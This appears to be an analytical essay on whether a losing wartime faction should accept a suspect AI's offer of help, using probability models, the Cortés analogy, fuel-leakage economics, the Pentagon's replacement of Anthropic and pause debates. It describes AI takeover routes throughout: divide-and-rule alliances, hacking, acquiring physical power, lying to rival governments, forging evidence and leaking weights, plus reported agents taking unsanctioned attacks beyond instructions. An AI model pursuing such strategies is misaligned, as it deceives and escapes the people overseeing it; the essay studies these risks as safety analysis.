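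Results on real equipment are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39 per cent success rate on hard challenges involving actual software and hardware, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite". OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for models that can attack many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. AISI believes its results support this rating for both Astra models.

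"Unaided" here means nobody helped during the attack. People still chose the target and supplied the machines, so the test measures ability and is weak evidence of what a model would do on its own initiative. However, during a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered AI agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In later simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software that others depend on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Exceeding instructions during a task is very different from seeking lasting power, but A's advisers can no longer assume that an AI will stay within its instructions when it can get around them.

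None of these tests involved physical power, and that omission matters a great deal for *s*. Suppose the advisers had reached 0.05 by multiplying four probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded: a 0.50 chance that the AI tries to take over alone, a 0.80 chance that it breaks into enough computers, a 0.25 chance that it acquires enough physical power, and a 0.50 chance that it survives efforts to stop it. Perfect hacking would raise the second figure to 1, but the product would rise only to about 0.06. If A's factories made the third step certain and changed nothing else, the product would rise to 0.20, the advisers' figure for *a*. Better hacking might also improve the AI's chances at the later steps, for instance by letting it capture robots. As armies automate, the third figure will rise even if A never accepts the offer.

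### Divide and rule

An AI that lacks physical power can look for people who have it and want more. Davidson calls this "divide and rule" and considers it a classic strategy for a misaligned AI. The AI offers greedy people a chance to gain power, and its own influence grows with theirs. He adds that people who attempt a takeover will probably make AI more dangerous. They may deploy it without proper safeguards, or carry out plans it wrote that they don't fully understand and nobody else has checked. A has a better motive, because it is defending itself against an invasion, but a government with three months left could easily do both.

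Davidson made the argument in an online discussion of Forethought's study, where an objector took nearly the opposite view. The objector supposed that a human dictator would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If a human takeover ended the race that makes AI dangerous, anyone who put the risk of AI takeover above 10 per cent should prefer a human takeover. A's ministers, who also count catastrophe as ten times as bad as defeat, could adapt this into a case for accepting the AI's help, because winning with it would end the contest that makes both governments reckless.

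The objection works only if human takeovers replace AI takeovers and futures with no takeover in proportion to how likely each was. One reply in the discussion was that human takeovers would mostly replace futures with no takeover. A plotter has to trust the AI to seize power for them, and can't easily use people to supervise it because most people oppose the plot. If the AI does hand power to the plotter, its training probably went well, and it probably wouldn't have taken over if there had been no plot.

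Suppose the overall risk of AI takeover is 20 per cent, but only 5 per cent in the futures where an AI would obey a human usurper. On the objector's scale, each successful human takeover counts as a loss of 0.10 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.05. The objector used the overall risk but should have used the 5 per cent.

The participants also disagreed about how much danger remains once a human has taken over. One side thought it would be much lower, partly because the domestic race would be over. The other side replied that the international race would continue and that a misaligned AI might keep a human leader in office for as long as he was useful. It added that a world careless enough to allow the coup had probably neglected basic safety work too. If the AI is certain to take control eventually, the risk is the same even if a human rules first.

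So if A wins with the AI's help and the AI behaves well, that is weak evidence that enlisting it prevented anything, because the AI would probably have been harmless if A had refused its help too. The victory might still prevent a takeover by another AI that B was building, if it stopped B's programme.

### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

Davidson believes that the conquistadors used divide and rule. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) describes how Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He entered its capital, Tenochtitlán, and took the emperor hostage. In 1520 the inhabitants rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans allied with Cortés, and others joined them. When he returned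 to attack the capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties and ruled their allies too.

Local people made up roughly 99 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlán. They also gave the Spaniards a place to recover when the Spaniards were weakest. Kokotajlo draws a parallel with AI. He imagines one group of humans with AI advisers defeating another group, rather than humans fighting robots. The advisers then turn out to be in charge.

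A Tlaxcalan refusal in the summer of 1520 might well have stopped Cortés. His men had just lost a battle and needed shelter, and it is hard to see them taking a city of 200,000 people without a large local army. At another time a refusal might have done less, because Cortés could have looked for allies elsewhere. Many city-states stayed loyal to the Aztecs and some tried to stay neutral, but others wanted Aztec rule to end.

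Other Spaniards would have come even if the Tlaxcalans had stopped Cortés. While he held the emperor captive, a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him. Eleven years after the fall of Tenochtitlán, Francisco Pizarro invaded the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers, and he too found local allies. Cortés's band was unlikely to win alone, but the chance that Spaniards would win without local allies was probably much higher over fifty years, counting all who might come. A's advisers face the same difference between *s* for this AI during this war and *s* for all the AIs that follow.

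How much the allies mattered is open to dispute, because smallpox was killing people on every side and would have spread whatever the Tlaxcalans decided. If disease was the main reason the Spanish won, a Tlaxcalan refusal would have mattered less. Kokotajlo at first responded to critics by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew that limit after reading three long histories, and said in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed. He points out that Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with the help of local allies, did so without a plague or a civil war. Still, Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and his three cases are all striking successes, so they can't show how often small forces fail.

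The comparison with Cortés is imperfect. An AI lacks the bodies and swords the Spaniards had, so it may depend on its partners even more than Cortés did. But the Tlaxcalans could have killed the few hundred exhausted men at their gates, while A can't destroy an AI that has copies elsewhere. A also has more evidence than the Tlaxcalans, who had little experience of Europeans, because it has its engineers' test results and knows what happened to the Tlaxcalans.

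## Would someone else accept the AI's help?

If the Tlaxcalans had turned Cortés away, he could have tried other cities that resented Aztec rule. Likewise, an AI that A turns away can try B, C or somebody A has never thought of. A's advisers put the replacement probability, *r*, at 0.80, not far above the threshold of about 0.73 at which A should switch from accepting exclusive help to refusing it.

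### Questions A can answer

A single figure for what everyone else will do is hard to check. Checking is easier if A asks, for each of the other factions, whether it will get the offer, could use it, would want to, and would act in time.

Whether B gets the offer depends mainly on whether an owner still has the AI contained. Using the help takes a data centre large enough to run the system, and factories or a command network for it to work on, which rules out most small groups. B has both, but is winning the war, so it would gain less from the help than A and has just as much to fear from the AI. C is at peace and would find it harder to justify the risk. "In time" needs a date, so suppose the advisers choose a year. Each probability in this table assumes that the answers above it were yes.

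| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the offer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Could use the help | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Would want it | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Would act within a year | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.39 | 0.16 |

If B and C decide independently, the chance that neither enlists the AI is 0.61 × 0.84, or 0.51, and *r* is 0.49. That may be too low, because multiplying several probabilities nearly always gives a modest result, even when each is high, and the table leaves out anyone A has overlooked. If the advisers add a 0.20 chance of an unknown taker, *r* rises to 0.59. Refusal then removes about 6 percentage points of risk, twice the earlier figure, and A should turn the AI down. These numbers are invented, as the 0.80 was, but A's intelligence service can investigate them, for example by counting B's data centres and finding out which of B's ministers distrust AI.

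A also needs to ask how much access the new partner would give the AI, because that affects *b*, the risk of that partnership. Suppose B and C would take the AI's advice but keep their factories under human orders, so that *b* is 0.15 instead of 0.20. With *r* at 0.59, A's refusal would reduce the risk by about 9 points.

### What a delay is worth

Refusing the AI's help can reduce risk even if someone else is certain to accept it (*r* = 1), because the replacement may take time. Suppose B will enlist the AI if A refuses, but needs three months to decide and connect the machines. Any partnership with the AI adds 2 points of risk a month, and in ten months engineers everywhere will have a test that can expose a hostile system. If A accepts today, the partnership adds 20 points of risk by then. If A refuses, the AI has a partner for only seven months, which adds 14 points, so refusing reduces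 the risk by 6 points.

The ten-month delay helps only if a test is on the way or A has another use for the time. Otherwise, it does little more than postpone the danger. It could even make things worse, because a partner the AI finds next year may have more robots.

### Many possible partners

An AI that can write to anyone may have far more than two candidates. Suppose *n* other factions get the offer and each declines with probability *q*, independently of the rest. All of them decline with probability *q*ⁿ, so

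*r* = 1 − *q*ⁿ.

If each other faction is 90 per cent likely to decline, *r* is only 0.10 with one faction, but 0.41 with five and 0.88 with twenty. Even if all twenty were cautious governments, the AI would probably find a partner, because it needs only one that misjudges the evidence or is desperate enough to ignore it.

That result depends heavily on the factions deciding independently, which is seldom realistic. Governments read the same test results, consult the same experts and talk to their allies. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the evidence against the AI is strong enough to convince everybody, and all decline. Otherwise it convinces nobody, and each faction declines with probability 0.5. Each faction is still 90 per cent likely to decline overall, but *r* is very different.

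| Other factions with the offer | Independent decisions | Shared evidence | All decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If the governments all see the same evidence, going from five of them to twenty hardly changes the chance that at least one accepts the AI's help, because most of the uncertainty is about the evidence rather than the individual governments.

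A can also learn from its own decision how the others are likely to judge. If A is about to refuse because of the engineers' tests, and A reasons much as the others do, the evidence is probably the convincing kind. In this example, the chance that it is convincing rises from 0.80 to about 0.89, and *r* for twenty others falls from 0.20 to 0.11. This change is separate from any influence A might have on the others. A learns less if it refuses for private reasons, such as a clause in its constitution.

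Decisions can also be negatively correlated. If each faction would accept the AI's help only when all the others refused, their 10 per cent chances would add up. With five other factions, *r* would be 0.50, and with ten, a replacement would be certain.

### The claim of full replacement in court

Coal companies and the governments that license them have long argued that refusing a mine achieves nothing, because other mines will supply the same coal. In the terms used here, they claim that *r* is 1 and *b* equals *a*. Two courts have closely examined that claim.

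The American case concerned four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, which would extend the life of two mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. US law requires federal agencies to compare a proposal with doing nothing. The Bureau of Land Management did so and concluded that national carbon dioxide emissions would not differ appreciably, reasoning that the same amount of coal would come from elsewhere. E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* describes this "perfect substitution" theory as a recurring agency argument.

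In the Tenth Circuit's *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the judges rejected the assumption that other mines would replace the lost coal. The bureau had only its own assertions to show that other mines could easily fill a gap of 230 million tons a year, or do so at a comparable price. The judges also found the assumption irrational, because the bureau admitted that replacement coal would cost more, and power companies burn less coal when its price rises. A government forecast on which the bureau relied included a scenario in which coal was 52 per cent more expensive in 2030 and the country used 16 per cent less of it.

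The Tenth Circuit found only that nobody may take for granted that other mines would replace all the coal when a decision depends on it. The court did not estimate how much coal other mines would supply or require the bureau to use an economic model. It told the bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force, and companies were already mining three of them.

The Australian judge had more power. The barrister Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7*, explains that he was deciding for himself whether a proposed mine should go ahead, not just reviewing an official's reasoning. In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), Chief Judge Brian Preston of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales refused consent for the Rocky Hill coal mine. He was not persuaded by the company's argument that other mines would take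 its place. AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019) credits his review of the latest expert evidence, including on the demand for coal. The judgment also dealt with the view and neighbouring land, so replacement was one issue among several.

### How much do others make up?

Economists call the share of one producer's cut that others make up "leakage". Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive it for oil from supply and demand. When somebody withholds a barrel, the price rises. Other producers respond by pumping more, and buyers respond by using less. If *S* is the extra amount that others produce for each dollar on the price, and *D* is the amount by which buyers cut back, then

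leakage = *S* / (*S* + *D*).

If buyers and other producers respond equally to price, the other producers make up half the barrel. They make up all of it only if buyers ignore the price completely, or if other producers can supply any amount at the old price. The formula gives the share for each barrel, so it also applies to a small producer, which barely moves the price but also has few barrels.

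Prest and colleagues estimate that, after accounting for leakage, withholding a barrel of oil avoids about 40 to 50 per cent of the emissions from producing and burning it. They varied their assumptions in 1.53 million simulations, and emissions fell in nearly 99 per cent of them. The reduction also depends on who supplies the replacement. Canadian oil sands are unusually dirty, at about 650 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent a barrel. Withholding one of these barrels avoids about 350 kilograms if the substitute comes from the world's oil fields in proportion to their output, but only 280 if it comes from other oil sands. Similarly, the effect of A's refusal depends partly on whether B would be more or less careful than A.

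The share of lost supply that others replace can also grow over time. In *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues (2026) studied how oil companies responded to 84 tax reforms between 2000 and 2019, then modelled a new 20-point royalty on oil in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Producers elsewhere would make up 16 to 37 per cent of the OECD's reduction in output in the first five years. By the end of the century they would make up 58 to 82 per cent, because higher prices would by then have led them to explore for and develop new fields. Over the whole period, the figure would be 47 to 73 per cent.

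All these rates come from models. Researchers can observe how companies respond to taxes, but, as Prest and colleagues acknowledge, they can't observe a well in one country making up for a closed well in another. A also can't use a leakage rate as *r*, because a rate of 60 per cent means that others replace 60 barrels in every hundred, whereas an AI either finds another partner or doesn't. A's refusal doesn't raise any price either, although the AI might create a similar effect by lowering its demands. If it stopped asking for authority over the factories, more factions would accept, but each would be giving it less.

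### The Pentagon finds other suppliers

In 2026 the US military replaced Anthropic, an AI supplier that would not provide its model Claude without limits on use. Much of what happened is on record, and the case is useful for seeing how quickly others step in after a refusal. But here the supplier refused, not someone who had been offered an AI's help, and the dispute was about what people would do with Claude rather than any aims of Claude's own. The Pentagon also turned to different models, whereas B would be taking the same system that A had rejected.

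In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote on 26 February that the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". Amodei promised to help with a smooth transition if the Pentagon chose another provider.

The Pentagon, officially the War Department, had a replacement for Anthropic the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) dates its deal for classified networks to 27 February. By May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that generals and investors were suddenly calling small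 defence start-ups too, so a count of possible replacements made in February would have been too low.

Much of the speed came from preparation. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) found that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all signed contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) describes a document in which OpenAI agreed to an expanded contract on 6 February, three weeks before Anthropic's public refusal. Some of OpenAI's new work might therefore have gone ahead whatever Anthropic did, so not all of it should be counted as replacement.

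Moving the work took much longer than signing the deals. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the military was still testing substitutes. On 10 September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) put the final withdrawal more than a month after the Pentagon's own deadline. Seven months would be too slow for anyone hoping to join A's three-month war. But the Pentagon was in less of a hurry than B might be, because it could keep using Claude in the meantime.

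It is unclear whether the replacement was as good as Claude. Michael told reporters that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Palantir, a military contractor, said the change had no operational impact. Both men had reasons to play down the loss. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to features missing from the military's platform, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

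The terms were looser than Anthropic's in some respects. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", and its contract bars the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control. It also kept its models in the cloud, under its own safety systems and with its own cleared staff involved. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons in practice. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data, a practice that Amodei had criticised. Biddle obtained a version of the contract that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the version was final, then withdrew the confirmation.

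So the Pentagon soon had other suppliers for nearly everything Claude had been doing. It is less clear whether any of them will supply AI for the two uses that Anthropic ruled out. OpenAI says it won't, and the War Department says only that the eight companies' systems are for "lawful operational use". Other companies may be willing to sell the Pentagon AI, but not for a particular use. A should likewise consider whether someone else would grant the AI's specific request, because C might well let the AI use a data centre and still refuse to connect it to an army.

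Anthropic's refusal also led the Pentagon to label it a supply-chain risk. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a federal judge in California ruled in August that the military could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for saying no. In September, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reported an appeals court ruling against Anthropic. Companies that expect such treatment have one more reason to accept, and so would a small state whose stronger ally wanted it to enlist the AI.

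### Which offers find a taker

Copying raises *r* more than anything else, because an AI with copies in several countries can approach every government at once, and its owner can't recall it. But copying may also make the AI's help non-exclusive, so the argument that the AI is bound to spread is also a reason to think that A's refusal would still remove a good deal of risk.

*r* is higher when there are many rivals, particularly if they fear one another, and when the AI makes its offers privately. Secrecy means that each government decides without seeing the others' test results, which makes their decisions closer to independent. The table shows that if the decisions were fully independent, at least one of twenty cautious governments would accept 88 per cent of the time. Secrecy also means that a government doesn't have to defend its choice in public.

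Someone else is less likely to accept the AI's help if only a few data centres can run the AI, if one owner holds the only copy, or if the evidence against the AI is clear and widely known. Large demands also lower *r*, because a government that would lend some computing power may refuse to hand over its command network. A faction in a short war may decline help that takes months to put to use.

The AI will also tell A about *r*. It may say that B is close to accepting, which could hurry A into accepting even if it were false. Given what the engineers caught the AI doing, A should get its estimate of B from another source.

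## Can one faction's refusal change what others do?

A's advisers have treated *r*, the chance that someone else enlists the AI if A refuses, as something for the intelligence service to find out. But B's ministers are trying to predict A in the same way, and their decision depends partly on what they expect A to do.

### Two outcomes that confirm themselves

Suppose again that the help is exclusive, that any partnership carries a 0.20 risk of catastrophe, and that the risk is 0.05 if the AI finds no partner. Refusal then removes 0.15 × (1 − *r*) of risk. Catastrophe counts as a loss of 10, so that reduction is worth 1.5 × (1 − *r*), while the AI's help is worth 0.4. A should refuse if

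1.5(1 − *r*) > 0.4

which is the same as

*r* < 1 − 0.4/1.5

or about 0.73. Above that figure, A should accept.

The table shows A's expected loss when the AI asks A first. Each entry is the chance of defeat (70 per cent without the AI's help and 30 per cent with it) plus ten times the risk of catastrophe.

| | B would refuse | B would accept |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| A accepts | 2.3 | 2.3 |

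A does best if both refuse and worst if it refuses alone. So if A is confident that B would refuse, it should refuse too, and if A is confident that B would accept, it should accept first.

B's ministers face a similar choice. B is winning, so suppose the help is worth only 0.2 to it, which puts its threshold at 1 − 0.2/1.5, or about 0.87. If each government is sure that the other would accept, both are above their thresholds, so both accept and their predictions are right. If each is sure that the other would refuse, both refuse, and their predictions are again right. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

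Both governments would prefer that both refuse, because the risk would then be 5 per cent instead of 20. But a false rumour could be enough to make both accept. The AI would only have to convince each cabinet that the other was about to say yes.

Mutual refusal may be more fragile than these figures suggest. The table gives A a 70 per cent chance of defeat if B has the AI. If that chance is 90 per cent, A's threshold drops to about 0.65. If each of the other factions is independently 90 per cent likely to refuse, A should refuse when there are twelve of them but accept when there are thirteen. And if A's ministers count defeat as a loss of more than 3.75, the help is worth more than 1.5, and A should accept even if it is certain that nobody else would.

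A doesn't have to predict what B will do if the AI can serve several factions at once. With the advisers' figure of 0.30 for the risk with two partners, A's refusal removes at least 10 percentage points of risk whether or not B joins. That reduction is worth 1.0, well above the value of the help.

### What B learns from a refusal

If faction A refuses the AI's help silently, faction B may still think A is desperate enough to accept, and may enlist the AI to prevent a partnership that A has already turned down.

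A public refusal can change *r*. Suppose B believes A's refusal is real and final. B then has to worry only about C and any unknown taker. A's advisers put C's chance of enlisting the AI at 0.16 and an unknown taker's at 0.20, which together give B a replacement probability of about 0.33. That is far below B's threshold of 0.87, so B should refuse too if it shares A's view of the danger. A's *r* then falls from 0.80 to 0.33, and A's refusal removes 10 points of risk instead of 3.

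B may not believe the announcement, though, since a government that had secretly accepted would also say it had refused. To make its refusal credible, A could let inspectors from C into its largest data centre, or lend C the whole building until the war ends. Even if B believes A, it will refuse too only if it fears the AI as A does. If B's engineers put the risk of a partnership at 6 per cent, B gains by accepting the AI's help whether or not A refuses. B also learns from the announcement that A will fight on without help, which may encourage B to attack harder.

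A can try to change B's view of the danger by sending it the offer and the engineers' test results, but this could alert B to an AI it may not have known about. The advisers estimated a 0.39 chance that B would enlist the AI, allowing for a 0.10 chance that B never got the offer. Disclosure effectively removes that 0.10 chance. If the test results lower B's desire for the help from 0.60 to 0.40, the estimate falls to 0.29. If B decides that the file is a trick and wants the help as much as before, the estimate rises to 0.43.

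Disclosure also lets the two governments compare what the AI has told them. It may have told each that the other was about to accept. Neither can check this alone, but they would discover the lie by comparing the messages.

An AI that makes offers to several groups risks exposure by each of them. Suppose it approaches them one at a time, and each has a 10 per cent chance of accepting, a 20 per cent chance of publishing the offer and a 70 per cent chance of declining quietly. Eventually one will accept or publish, and two times in three it will publish. The AI could reduce the risk by writing to everyone at once or by working through companies that seem unconnected. Exposure also matters less once an AI no longer needs to hide. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 wrote to dozens of national leaders only after it had leaked its own weights.

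A could also promise to refuse only as long as B does. If the help is not exclusive, B can then no longer hope to be the only side with the AI, because A could enlist it too. But if the help is exclusive, A can't carry out that threat, because it can't get the AI once B has it.

A conditional refusal also depends on A being able to tell whether B has accepted the AI's help. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, includes the worry that China might agree to a joint pause in AI training and then secretly break the agreement. A would have the same worry about B, and to release A from its promise, the AI could forge evidence that B had accepted. A report from neutral inspectors would be harder to forge than an intercepted message.

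### What rivals should know about each other

More openness between rivals does not always make them safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The chance that this AI works as intended, rather than causing a disaster, equals the winner's safety level. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is their enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

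Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, as opposed to watching another team win, is worth *e* times the level of safety. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the cost balance when

safety = µ / (*en*)

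or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. A larger µ makes disaster less likely, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners gains a team less.

The paper works out two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which everyone knows everyone's. With µ at 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
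|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams know the least about capabilities. Adding teams raises the risk throughout this table, but it can lower the risk if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

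When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second. If the second team drops out, the leader can take more care. Faction A is behind faction B, so refusing publicly might make it easier for B to refuse as well. If A instead showed off its new drone designs, B would have a reason to hurry.

A should still share its test results. In this model, the harmful information is about who is ahead, and every team already knows how dangerous it is to cut corners. But B may have misjudged that danger. Armstrong and colleagues want rivals to build trust, start joint projects and agree to take fewer risks, and they also warn that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of trust. The teams in their model choose a level of safety once, without seeing what the others do, so the model can't show whether B would believe an announcement.

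### Disunity before a common threat

In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) ask why people who share a threat so often fail to unite against it. Their motivating example is workers who are losing their livelihoods to AI and others who will lose theirs later, but their model applies to conflicts in general.

A movement in *m* parts fights an opponent in *n* parts, one battle at a time. Each battle moves the front by one part, and the war ends when one side has no parts left. In the simplest version, each side's chance of winning a battle is proportional to the size of its part. If the opponent's total strength is *k* times the movement's, and *x* = *km*/*n*, the movement wins the war with probability

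(1 − *x*ᵐ) / (1 − *x*ᵐ⁺ⁿ)

unless *x* is 1, when the probability is *m*/(*m* + *n*).

Suppose A, B and C face a single AI that is twice as strong as all three together. They win 33 per cent of the time if they unite, 24 per cent as two equal blocs and 17 per cent as three separate states. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against any sufficiently strong opponent, but it may not be best against a weak one. If the AI has 0.3 times the states' combined strength, they win 77 per cent of the time as one bloc and 82 per cent as two, because two blocs can lose one battle and still win the war.

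Unity requires sacrifice, and any member can veto it. A member agrees only if the increase in the movement's chance of winning, multiplied by the value that member places on victory, exceeds its share of the sacrifice. Similarly, A refuses only if its gain, 1.5 × (1 − *r*), exceeds its sacrifice of 0.4.

Members may wrongly stand aside because they care too little about the future, underestimate the harm, or expect to gain from the opponent's victory. They may also think that the movement will win without them or that it will lose whatever they do, a belief Park and Tegmark call defeatism. For example, a minister who believes that the AI is 50 times as strong as the three states would expect two blocs to win 1 per cent of the time and a united front 2 per cent, a gain hardly worth a sacrifice. If the AI is only twice as strong, standing aside lowers the chance of winning by more than 9 percentage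 points. Overestimating *r* has a similar effect, because A then sees little gain in refusing and accepts.

The historical support for the model is thin. Park and Tegmark match its predictions with corporate campaigns, wars and remarks by AI executives, and call this preliminary corroboration. But they picked examples that fit, so the examples illustrate the model without testing it. The model may also understate the damage one defector can do. In Park and Tegmark's version, a member who hopes for the opponent's victory only blocks unity, but a faction that enlists a hostile AI also gives it factories.

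### The argument over stopping alone

AI companies face a similar choice when deciding whether to halt work on more powerful models while their rivals carry on. In autumn 2026, Alexander wrote the post "Against SURA", where SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the definition of SURA, under which companies and countries that worry about AI should stop building it even if they expect others to continue, and worried employees should quit.

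Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's case but disagrees with it. On Alexander's view, a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen. Much of the remaining hope therefore depends on having careful companies in front when the attempt to get a pause fails, and telling those companies to stop gives up that hope. In A's terms, Alexander thinks that *r* is high and *b* is greater than *a*. Mowshowitz replies that many actions help both with getting a pause and with keeping careful companies in front, and that moderate pressure to stop may do so too.

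*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes comparisons Alexander has used to defend his view. Alexander would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace counters with a world in which firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone. One state is secretly building an arsenal to take power by threatening extinction, and another is racing to do the same first. Pace asks whether anyone should reward the second state. His example is closer to the case of a suspect AI, which also endangers its partner's own population. But it does not resolve Alexander's main worry, because if one state gives up its arsenal, the other's still exists.

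*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving defends a version in which a company announces that it has stopped capabilities research and moves the staff to alignment and products. The company defines the pause to suit its own structure, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. If others do not pause in response, it resumes training.

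Refusing for a limited time does less harm if a faction is wrong about what the others will do. Faction A could refuse the AI's help for two weeks and watch what faction B does. That works if the AI will repeat its offer, but if it will help only one faction, B might accept in the meantime.

Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do than to pause outright. Such a promise would require them to act later on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies tend not to do. A's cabinet would have the same difficulty if it had to judge from a line of lorries outside B's data centre whether B had enlisted the AI.

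### Six weeks' delay and three days' effect

Soon after this exchange, Anthropic decided on its own to delay pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Amodei, as saying that the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

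This was a much smaller step than Irving's pause. Anthropic continued its other research and did not make the delay depend on what rivals did. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that when Anthropic delays the run by six weeks, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones. The effect is so small largely because research continues during the delay.

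A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Even these delays are modest, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

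Lifland thinks the figure, two to three days, is slightly too low. The figure also measures only time, so it wouldn't include the reduction in risk if six weeks of security work prevented the theft of a model. It also leaves out anything other companies or governments do because Anthropic waited.

That influence could matter more than the delay itself. Lifland's group expects a 60-to-90-day waiting period for every new model to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. If Anthropic's example made such a rule 5 percentage points more likely, the expected gain would be three days, about the same as the direct effect of Anthropic's own delay. The 5 points are an assumption, since nobody has measured this influence. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, but supporting a rule is a much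 smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

Amodei believes a company's example strongly influences other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. His evidence is his own experience, and it concerns practices that help a company hire people. Companies may be less willing to copy a decision to give up six weeks in a race.

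Examples can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic, by competing at the frontier, leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices. A pause could also backfire if a rival saw a chance to overtake.

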